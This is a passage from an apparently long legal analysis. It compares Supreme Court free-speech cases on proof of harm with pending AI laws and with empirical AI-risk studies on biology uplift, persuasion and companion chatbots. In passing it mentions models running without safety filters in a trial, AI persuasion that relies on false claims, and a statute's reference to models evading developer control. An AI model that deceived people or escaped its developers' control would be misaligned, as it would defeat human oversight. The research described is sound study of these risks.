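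The example is a strong reason to distrust a rule that lets consensus settle the matter, but a weaker reason to ignore consensus altogether, since a court could treat it as evidence and still examine the quality of the research behind it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who had succeeded Breyer in 2022, was the only dissenter. She relied on the medical profession's "broad consensus" that the therapy is ineffective and harmful, and on the states' long history of regulating medicine. She argued that the law requires competence in the treatment of patients and leaves debate to other settings.

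Colorado also pointed out that patients can sue therapists for bad advice. The Supreme Court replied that malpractice suits require exacting proof that a breach of duty injured the patient, which leaves room for protected speech. Colorado's ban, by contrast, applied before anyone had shown an injury. States can therefore still hold therapists liable for harm their speech causes, even where they cannot forbid the speech in advance.

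Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, agreed with the eight-justice majority but wrote that a content-based law on medical speech would raise "a different and more difficult question" if it took no side. She would relax the scrutiny where there is no realistic possibility that the government is suppressing ideas. The American Constitution Society (2026) expects Colorado's medical evidence to satisfy strict scrutiny when the lower courts apply it. That evidence might establish a compelling interest in protecting children. But Colorado would still have to justify silencing only one side, and proof of harm may not be enough.

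### Minors and social media

Judges have had many chances to apply *Brown* to laws on minors' use of social media. The Congressional Research Service found that federal trial judges have ruled against most of these laws, usually under strict scrutiny. Ohio's law required platforms to get a parent's consent before opening an account for a child under 16. A trial judge permanently blocked it in April 2025, but two of three Sixth Circuit judges voted to reverse that ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* on 18 June 2026. Of those two, only Eric Clay weighed the evidence. Alice Batchelder ruled for Ohio because the industry had not shown how the law would apply across all the platforms it covered.

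Clay applied strict scrutiny but accepted less than proof of causation. He acknowledged that much of the evidence linking social media to poor mental health "establishes only correlation", although some experiments had suggested a causal effect. He thought it was enough that the link was "neither novel nor implausible". The wording comes from *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), a campaign contributions case in which the Supreme Court said that the amount of evidence a government needs varies with how novel and plausible its claim is. Clay also faulted the industry for offering no evidence that other media have the same effects, although under *Brown* the state bears the risk of uncertainty. Calvert (2026) objected in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* that Clay had not required a direct causal link. Clay's answer was that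 Ohio was worried about the effects of using social media in general, whereas California had singled out one kind of content.

Kevin Ritz, dissenting in the Sixth Circuit, did not doubt that social media can harm minors. He would have struck down the parental-consent law because a parent's one-time consent does nothing to prevent later sleep loss or bullying, a flaw he compared with California's exemption for relatives. In the Middle District of Louisiana's *NetChoice v. Murrill* (2025), the judge noted that the state's expert had included only studies showing correlation. He then assumed that social media causes harm and struck the law down as both too broad and too narrow. Judges therefore still ask about causation, but a state that proved it could lose because of how its law is designed. Florida has avoided strict scrutiny so far because another appeals court held its law content-neutral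 in November 2025 and let the state enforce it during the appeal.

### Testing the explanations

The table compares the Supreme Court's main decisions. "Deference" here means how far the justices accepted the government's view of the harm.

| Case | What the government restricted | Test | Evidence of harm | Deference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ginsberg* (1968) | Selling sexual magazines to minors | Rational basis review | Studies had neither proved nor disproved it | Almost complete | Upheld |
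| *Turner* (1994, 1997) | Cable companies' choice of channels | Intermediate scrutiny | A forecast, later backed by a very large record | Substantial | Sent back, then upheld |
| *Fox* (2009) | Swearing on broadcast television | Administrative law | The belief that children imitate what they see | High | Upheld, without deciding the First Amendment question |
| *Holder* (2010) | Training and advising terrorist groups | "More demanding" than intermediate scrutiny | A finding by Congress and an official's statement | High | Upheld |
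| *Brown* (2011) | Selling violent games to minors | Strict scrutiny | Disputed experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies | None | Struck down |
| *Alvarez* (2012) | Lies about military medals | Four justices used a test close to strict scrutiny | None that respect for medals had fallen | None from those four | Struck down |
| *Williams-Yulee* (2015) | Judicial candidates' requests for money | Strict scrutiny | None that a record could easily show | High | Upheld |
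| *TikTok* (2025) | Foreign control of an app | Intermediate scrutiny | China's past collection of data | Substantial | Upheld |
| *Paxton* (2025) | Sexual websites without age checks | Intermediate scrutiny | No new proof required | High | Upheld |
| *Chiles* (2026) | Talk therapy to change a minor's orientation or identity | Strict scrutiny | Associations with harm, and professional consensus | None to the consensus | Sent back for strict scrutiny |

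The level of scrutiny is consistent with most of these results. The government eventually won every case the Court decided under rational basis review or intermediate scrutiny, and it lost in *Brown* and *Alvarez*. *Holder*, *Williams-Yulee* and *Burson* are exceptions, because the Court upheld those laws under demanding tests on little evidence. The exceptions from lower courts are the appeals court's ruling on TikTok and Clay's opinion on Ohio's law.

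This explanation also leaves much unexplained, because judges disagree about which level of scrutiny to apply. Three courts applied three different levels to the Texas age-check law. By choosing a level, a judge often decides how much the evidence will matter before considering any of it.

The kind of harm at stake may partly explain when courts defer. *Holder* and *TikTok* both involved national security, where officials may hold secret information and a mistake could lead to deaths. But the Court refused to accept the government's security forecast in *New York Times v. United States* (1971), when it allowed newspapers to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government in that case wanted to stop publication in advance, which courts almost never allow. *Turner* is a clearer exception, because the Court gave Congress substantial deference on a prediction about the finances of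 television stations.

Harm to children explains the outcomes even less. New York and California both claimed that certain material harms children, but New York won *Ginsberg* with weaker research than California had when it lost *Brown*. Sexual content doesn't fully explain the outcomes either. States won *Ginsberg* and *Paxton*, which both involved sexual material, but the federal government lost *Playboy* even though the Court accepted its interest in keeping sexual images from children.

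Another possibility is that judges trust Congress more than state legislatures. In the 1997 *Turner* decision, the Court said that Congress is better equipped than judges to collect and assess large amounts of data, and that deference respects Congress's power to make national policy. *Holder* and *TikTok* fit this account, as do the defeats of California and Colorado. But Congress lost *Alvarez* and *Playboy*, while states won *Ginsberg*, *Burson* and *Paxton*, and the rule upheld in *Williams-Yulee* came from a state supreme court. In *Brown*, Scalia set *Turner* aside because it involved a content-neutral law, and that reason would apply equally to an act of Congress.

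Some critics think the justices defer to legislatures when they like the result. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* compares that case with *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which the Court let Tennessee ban puberty blockers and hormones for transgender minors although major medical bodies supported the treatment. It concludes that the deciding factor "is which outcome the Court prefers". But *Skrmetti* was about equal protection and medical treatment, not speech, and the Court used rational basis review. Kagan and Sotomayor also voted against Tennessee's ban and for Chiles, which is hard to explain by a preference about transgender minors. A preference for particular results also doesn't easily explain a unanimous decision like *TikTok*.

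The charge of inconsistency is more convincing against individual justices. Breyer supplied the fifth vote for deferring to Congress in *Turner*, refused to defer in *Fox* and *Holder*, and deferred to California in *Brown*. Scalia accepted thin evidence in *Fox* and *Holder* but rejected much more evidence in *Brown*. But most of Scalia's votes fit his view that the government needs proof only when it restricts speech that Americans have traditionally protected. Americans had long restricted indecency and campaigning at the polls, and he saw no tradition of protecting lies like Alvarez's. *Holder* is the exception, because nobody identified a tradition of punishing people for teaching international law.

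In several of the cases that break the pattern, the justices also thought better evidence could not be obtained. Roberts said so about terrorist groups in *Holder* and about public confidence in judges in *Williams-Yulee*, and Scalia said so about swearing in *Fox*. In *Brown*, researchers had been running experiments on violent games for years, so the majority had results it could criticize. A state may therefore be worse off with many disputed studies than with none. This explanation does not fit *Alvarez*, where Kennedy demanded evidence about respect for medals, which is also hard to measure. It also depends on the judges being right about what researchers can find out. Alito warned in *Brown* that proof about games might be unobtainable too, and the majority did not say what a state should do if he was right.

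## Which AI laws would have to meet the test in Brown?

The demand for proof in *Brown* applies only to AI laws that restrict protected speech because of its content, and many do not. For example, a duty to guard an AI system against theft does not regulate what the system writes, but a rule against flattering children depends on the words a chatbot uses. The table gives the test that each main kind of AI law would probably face. It treats research papers separately from model weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine a model's output. Courts have decided few of these questions, so most of the entries are predictions.

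| Kind of law | Example | Probable test | Does the demand for proof in *Brown* apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a model may say | California's rules for companion chatbots used by minors | Strict scrutiny | Yes, if the output is protected speech |
| Required disclosures | California's AB 2013 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | One of two easier tests for commercial speech | Only if a court decides that the speech is not commercial |
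| Testing, security and licensing duties | California's SB 1047, which never became law | Intermediate scrutiny or rational basis review | Probably not, unless the duty depends on the ideas a model expresses |
| Limits on publishing model weights | SB 1047's restrictions on open release | Disputed | Only if the weights are protected speech |
| Limits on publishing research | A ban on papers that explain a dangerous technique | Strict scrutiny | Yes |

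### Is AI output protected speech?

California accepted in *Brown* that video games were speech. A state that limits chatbot output could argue that the output is not speech, because no person chooses the words.

Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A teenager had taken his own life after conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued the company behind it. Conway refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that generates text in products like ChatGPT. The ruling came early in a suit for damages and does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed it because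 the parties later settled. Conway also accepted that a company with better arguments might still show that its chatbot's output was speech.

In 2024, the law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein made the case against First Amendment protection for AI output in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that developers do not build a general AI system to convey any particular message. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing, and it can name a favourite Beatle that neither the engineers nor the user would choose. A narrative video game, they argued, does convey something from its creator's mind. On their view, a state could accept everything Scalia wrote about games and still deny that a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech.

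Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues the opposite on two grounds. The first is the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipient's rights, so Barthold argues that the origin of a text does not matter. He also cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the suggestion that people have a right only to whatever output remains after the government has regulated the developer. In that case, the Court struck down a city ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them, because booksellers would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read.

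Barthold's second ground is editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. Barthold thinks AI companies do the same when they choose training data, set objectives for a model's behaviour and decide what it should refuse. He attributes to Conway and Justice Amy Coney Barrett the idea that a person must have made an expressive choice about the output itself, and he rejects it.

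The two sides disagree more about which test the First Amendment requires than about whether it applies. Salib and his co-authors agree that a state could not forbid AI systems to criticise the government, and they accept that users have rights as listeners. They say courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny when a case involves only listeners or tools for expression. *Lamont* is a difficult precedent for them because the Court protected the listener there without applying a more lenient test. But the propaganda in *Lamont* was written by people, and the law singled it out for its politics.

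The argument from editorial control is stronger for some outputs than for others. A developer that trains a model to be warm and encouraging has made a choice about tone, and a law against flattery would override that choice. The developer has made no comparable choice about a sentence that nobody at the company foresaw. Developers also tend to tell users that a model's statements are not the company's own, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they are the company's expression.

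### What a chatbot may say to a child

California's Senate Bill 1119, called Adam's Law, is the closest successor to the law in *Brown*. Its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from encouraging suicide or drug use in conversations with users who may be minors. A chatbot also must not claim to be human, encourage a minor to hide the conversations, discourage the minor from raising health or safety concerns with appropriate people, claim a "special or unique understanding" of the minor, or use excessive praise or flattery.

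A court would probably consider these rules content-based, since an official must read what a chatbot wrote to know whether its operator broke the law. In *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, the free speech organisation FIRE points out that the Court in *Brown* denied states a "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed" and refused to treat games differently because they are interactive. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, California would have to prove that a chatbot's flattery harms minors, much as it had to prove that violent games do. FIRE also asks how an operator can tell when praise becomes excessive, much as Alito complained that nobody could tell which games California had restricted.

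New York adopted stricter limits in October 2026. According to *Chatbots für Minderjährige beschränkt*, a report by the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova, chatbots in New York may not praise minors at all or ask about their feelings. A ban on all praise is clearer than a ban on excessive praise, but it restricts more speech, so the state would find it harder to show that the law is narrowly drawn.

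States have some ways to avoid strict scrutiny for these rules. In *Chiles*, Kagan was willing to relax it for laws that pose no real threat to the expression of ideas, but only one other justice joined her. A rule against telling a child to keep secrets seems a good candidate for that approach. The ban on claiming to be human may be easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, and a customer who thinks a chatbot is a person is wrong about the product.

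Other parts of Adam's Law apply regardless of what the chatbot says. By default, operators must limit a minor to one hour at a time and two hours a day, turn off push notifications and stop the chatbot from remembering earlier conversations. California can argue that these settings are content-neutral and should face intermediate scrutiny. FIRE objects that a time limit cuts off lawful expression and that disabling memory restricts the information a user receives. Those objections show that the settings burden speech, but not that the burden depends on the content.

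California could still lose under intermediate scrutiny. In 2026 a federal judge in Arkansas blocked a law on minors' use of social media and found that most of its provisions would probably fail "even under intermediate scrutiny", according to Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas, but faces forever war against age assurance*.

Adam's Law could also affect adults, because an operator must either rely on a signal of the user's age or apply the children's rules to everyone. The ruling for Texas in *Paxton* may not help California, because most chatbot conversations are not obscene for minors.

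### Disclosures and scientific disagreement

A law that dictates what a company must publish regulates the company's speech, so courts usually start with strict scrutiny. But they apply easier tests to commercial speech, which includes advertising and, in some courts, other information that helps customers choose a product.

The easiest test to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under this test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

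*Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by electricity companies, sets a stricter test. Under this form of intermediate scrutiny, the government's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that judges disagree about when to apply *Zauderer* and when to apply *Central Hudson*. Some use *Zauderer* for required disclosures and *Central Hudson* for restrictions. A minority would limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements. The choice matters because most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*.

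Companies have therefore often argued that a disclosure is controversial. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required at pregnancy centres, partly because the notices concerned abortion. Lower courts then had to decide whether a scientific dispute could make a warning controversial too.

In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a mobile phone in a trouser or shirt pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The judges acknowledged that people disagreed about the dangers, but said the notice did not make shops take sides in "a heated political controversy".

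Courts later rejected California's cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms when starchy food is fried or baked, and for glyphosate, a weedkiller. The judges treated the scientific debate over the cancer risk as a controversy, so *Zauderer* did not apply. The wording of the notices may partly explain the different outcomes. The phone notice described the federal guidelines accurately whether or not the radiation was dangerous, while the cancer warnings told customers about a risk that scientists disputed.

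Scientific disagreement therefore weakens a required warning much as it weakened California's law in *Brown*. Callahan had used similar reasoning in 2009, when she struck down the "18" label on games because it conveyed the state's controversial opinion. For a commercial warning, though, courts usually move from the *Zauderer* test to the *Central Hudson* test, which is still easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. The rule also gives a company that dislikes a warning a reason to seek out scientists who doubt the risk.

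NetChoice, the trade group for social media companies, made a similar argument when it sued in November 2026 to stop New York from requiring mental health warnings on their platforms. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reported NetChoice's claim that the law would force companies to deliver "the state's preferred message", and noted that a court had already blocked a similar law in Colorado. A law that made AI developers warn customers of a possible catastrophe would be open to the same objection, since experts dispute that risk.

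Some AI disclosures avoid this problem. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators of AI companions to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. No expert disputes that statement, so the requirement fits *Zauderer* well.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require more complicated disclosures. SB 53 makes developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, publish safety frameworks and explain how they assess and reduce risks. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI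 Models*. These developers must publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for disclosing incidents.

The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain attacks or crimes without human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

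Incident reports and descriptions of a company's safety measures state facts, but an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is a judgment. The Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses report on risks to children, because the reports required them to "opine on" harmful content. A challenger could make the same argument against required assessments of catastrophic risk. California could answer that judging whether other people's speech is harmful risks censorship, whereas judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon does not.

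California might also have to show that safety reports are commercial speech. A customer choosing a model may care how its developer trained it, but less about whether it could help a stranger attack a power grid. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, tie them to a product or service, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. If SB 53 strayed far enough from that advice for a court to apply strict scrutiny, California would need firm proof of the danger, even though the law only requires companies to publish information.

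### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013 is an early test for laws of this kind. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems available in California. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that California was trying to expose biased data and indirectly influence the views expressed by xAI's model, Grok.

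Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. In extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries help people compare models. He wrote that a customer might want to know whether developers had trained a model on certain medical data, and that there is nothing political about that. The language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and no legislator had used it. Bernal was inclined to see the information as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements.

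xAI doubted that the summaries would be of any value to consumers. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use them. He relied on common sense for this, where the majority in *Brown* had demanded proof. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since the evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that California had demanded more than necessary.

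xAI also claimed that the law would expose trade secrets and take its property without compensation. Bernal found the trade secret claim too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* observes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to explain why it cannot.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in a brief reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often defends free speech against the government, took California's side. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, it argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

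*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a panel of judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and seemed sceptical of xAI's case. The judges cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The climate decisions may also help SB 53, because both climate and AI safety disclosures can concern harm to the public at large. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Even if California wins the appeal, the ruling might establish only that xAI has not yet shown it would probably win the case.

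### Testing, security and licensing

Developers can comply with many safety duties without publishing or withholding ideas. If a law requires them to protect their servers from thieves, a court might apply rational basis review, as it would to most business regulation. A testing requirement is harder to classify, because experts test a language model by reading what it writes.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, shows how such a duty might work. The developer of a frontier model would have had to certify that it had reasonably ruled out certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that could kill many people, or else take precautions against dangerous use. In their Lawfare essay, Salib and his co-authors imagined experts trying to persuade a model to design such a weapon. If they succeeded, the developer would have to add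 controls or shelve the model.

They thought a court would apply the intermediate test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. That test applies to laws that burden expression only incidentally and whose aim is unrelated to suppressing it. They compared SB 1047 to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They also described versions of the bill that might fail, including one in which officials set a safety standard that no developer could meet.

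The comparison works well for tests of whether a model can break into computers, since an attack on a computer is conduct. It works less well when the danger lies in an explanation the model writes, such as how to make a weapon, because the test then depends on what the explanation says. A state would still have a good argument that it is concerned about the weapon and isn't trying to suppress an opinion.

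Fairness duties are easier to portray as restrictions on ideas. In April 2026, xAI challenged a Colorado law that required developers of AI systems used in decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI claimed that it would have to redesign or retrain Grok to express the state's view of fairness (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*). A court that accepted this claim would treat the duty as viewpoint discrimination, the defect that the Supreme Court found in *Chiles*. Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

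If a licensing law let officials reject a model because of what it might generate, the developer would also call the refusal a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. A licence that depended only on security or on a model's ability to attack computers would be easier to defend.

### Model weights and research

SB 1047 would also have restricted some open releases, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot stop people who have copies from removing its safeguards, so it may be unable to promise that nobody will use the model dangerously.

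Salib and his co-authors argued in the Lawfare essay that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because training produces them automatically and nobody can read a message in them. Courts have upheld restrictions on code because of what the code does, even when programmers had written it and could read it. By that reasoning, a state may restrict weights because they enable dangerous acts.

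Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replied that this confuses an AI system's algorithm with its weights. He accepted that an algorithm is a set of instructions, and that courts usually apply the *O'Brien* test to limits on instructions. But he argued that the weights are data representing the speech used in training. People choose that speech, he noted, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different results from one trained on MSNBC. He also thinks it doesn't matter that people cannot read the weights, since nobody can read the marks on a CD either. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models.

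The comparison with a CD is only partly convincing, because a CD player plays a recording that someone made, while a model can produce sentences that nobody wrote or expected. Paradis's point about choosing the training data is harder to answer after *Moody*. But even if the weights express a point of view because of those choices, a safety law may apply regardless of what that view is. SB 1047 would have treated the Fox News model and the MSNBC model alike if both could help someone make a weapon.

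Both challengers and defenders of AI laws could cite *Holder*. The Court treated the ban on advising terrorist groups as content-based, which suggests that a law against distributing dangerous know-how is content-based too. But it upheld the ban on little evidence. Paradis notes that courts have sometimes upheld national security laws under strict scrutiny.

People write research papers to communicate ideas to other people, so it is clear who is speaking. A law that barred a scientist from publishing a method for removing a model's safeguards would restrict the paper because of its content. The government would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and if it tried to stop publication in advance, it would also face the rule against prior restraints. The government could more easily require a laboratory to control access to a model's weights than forbid its researchers to explain how they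 trained the model.

### Suits still to come

More challenges are likely. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law that bans AI tools that create realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a judge denied a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not need to decide how much proof of harm the First Amendment requires. xAI appealed.

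As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether evidence of catastrophic AI risk can justify a limit on speech. xAI's suits concern training data, discrimination and sexual images, and *Garcia* concerned a single death. Nobody appears to have challenged the RAISE Act. A developer could sue before it takes effect, as the games industry did over California's law in 2005.

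## How does the evidence on AI risk compare with the video game studies?

For some AI risks, researchers now have better experiments than psychologists had on violent games in 2011. For catastrophes, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, they can test only some of the steps that might lead to one. Scalia's criticisms of California's studies suggest asking of each kind of evidence whether it shows causation, how large the effect is, whether other things have the same effect, and whether what researchers measured is a good proxy for the harm legislators fear.

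In debates about AI, the comparison with other sources of harm is called marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If 6 in 100 beginners can carry out a dangerous procedure with a search engine and 7 in 100 can do it with a chatbot, the chatbot adds one success in 100, even though all seven who succeeded with it used it. California lost on a similar comparison, because Anderson had testified that games had about the same effects as television.

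### A laboratory trial in biology

AI companies and governments worry that an AI model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that idea in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory, without being taught the techniques, on tasks that simulate how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence.

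Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The design can show causation, and it avoids the problem of mismatched games because both groups had the same laboratory, tasks and time. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The internet-only group makes this a direct test of marginal risk. Without that group, the study would have shown only that about 5 per cent of beginners succeeded with AI, which might have sounded alarming.

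The trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference. Hong's team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

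Some secondary results favoured the people who had AI. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others. That difference was just short of statistical significance. But Hong's team had registered its main outcome before the trial began, so it could not replace that outcome with the cell result.

Growing cells for weeks resembles making a weapon much more closely than blasting noise at a stranger resembles fighting, but it is still a substitute. The team supplied the materials and separated the work into tasks, while an attacker would have to obtain everything, combine the steps and spread the result. Causing an outbreak "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells", the microbiologist Michael Imperiale said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.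 The trial could also understate the danger, because a trained biologist might get more out of the same model. In *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's co-authors acknowledged that it directly addressed only the threat from novices and that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. On eight sets of biology problems, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners limited to the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores available. Only 57 people took part, and the assignment was not fully random because the ten without a scientific background alternated between working with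 AI and without it.

Together the two studies leave a gap like the one in California's evidence, which showed causation only for trivial behaviour. AI clearly helps beginners answer questions about biology, but nobody has shown that it helps them finish the laboratory work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the conversations and notebooks from Hong's trial to find out why people failed at joining pieces of DNA. Hong's team had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also ordered wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Much of the failure may therefore have come from bad advice rather than poor lab technique. The models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could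 find a larger effect. No repeat of the trial with newer models appears to have been published.

Forecasts are weaker evidence than any of this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster surveyed before the results expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed, more than five times the true figure.

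### Persuasion

The strongest experiments on AI measure how well it changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 people, each with a plan registered in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, then rated it again. A control group had a neutral chat with an AI model instead, so that the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

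The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. This is a demanding test of marginal risk because these are some of the best persuaders a campaign could hire.

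The researchers also tested why AI did better, a step that Posner had found missing from the early video game studies. They suspected the speed and length of its replies. When they limited AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p. The experiment measured real behaviour, though donating cost participants at most £1.

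Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. They do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

It is also unclear how much of this counts as harm. A person who changes their mind after hearing good arguments has not been injured, and Save the Children is a respectable cause. A legislature would worry more about falsehoods, but the evidence about them is weaker. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. But the researchers did not randomly vary the accuracy of the claims,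 so these findings show only correlation. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes, and voters may not give a campaign's chatbot that long.

### Companion chatbots

The research on companion chatbots, the subject of California's Adam's Law, is closest to the games research in its methods and weaknesses. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants assigned to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with others assigned to play word games. It found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or effects on relationships. But the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two, which could mean that the chatbot made people more sociable or that it left them wanting something it could not provide.

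Random assignment lets this study show causation, but devoted users spend much more than ten minutes a day with chatbots. The study may also have missed a small effect, and it compared chatbots with word games, so it cannot show whether chatbots are worse than social media or television.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period and reaches a more worrying conclusion. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, the service involved in the *Garcia* case, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They found that sustained use of a chatbot as a companion predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with other people.

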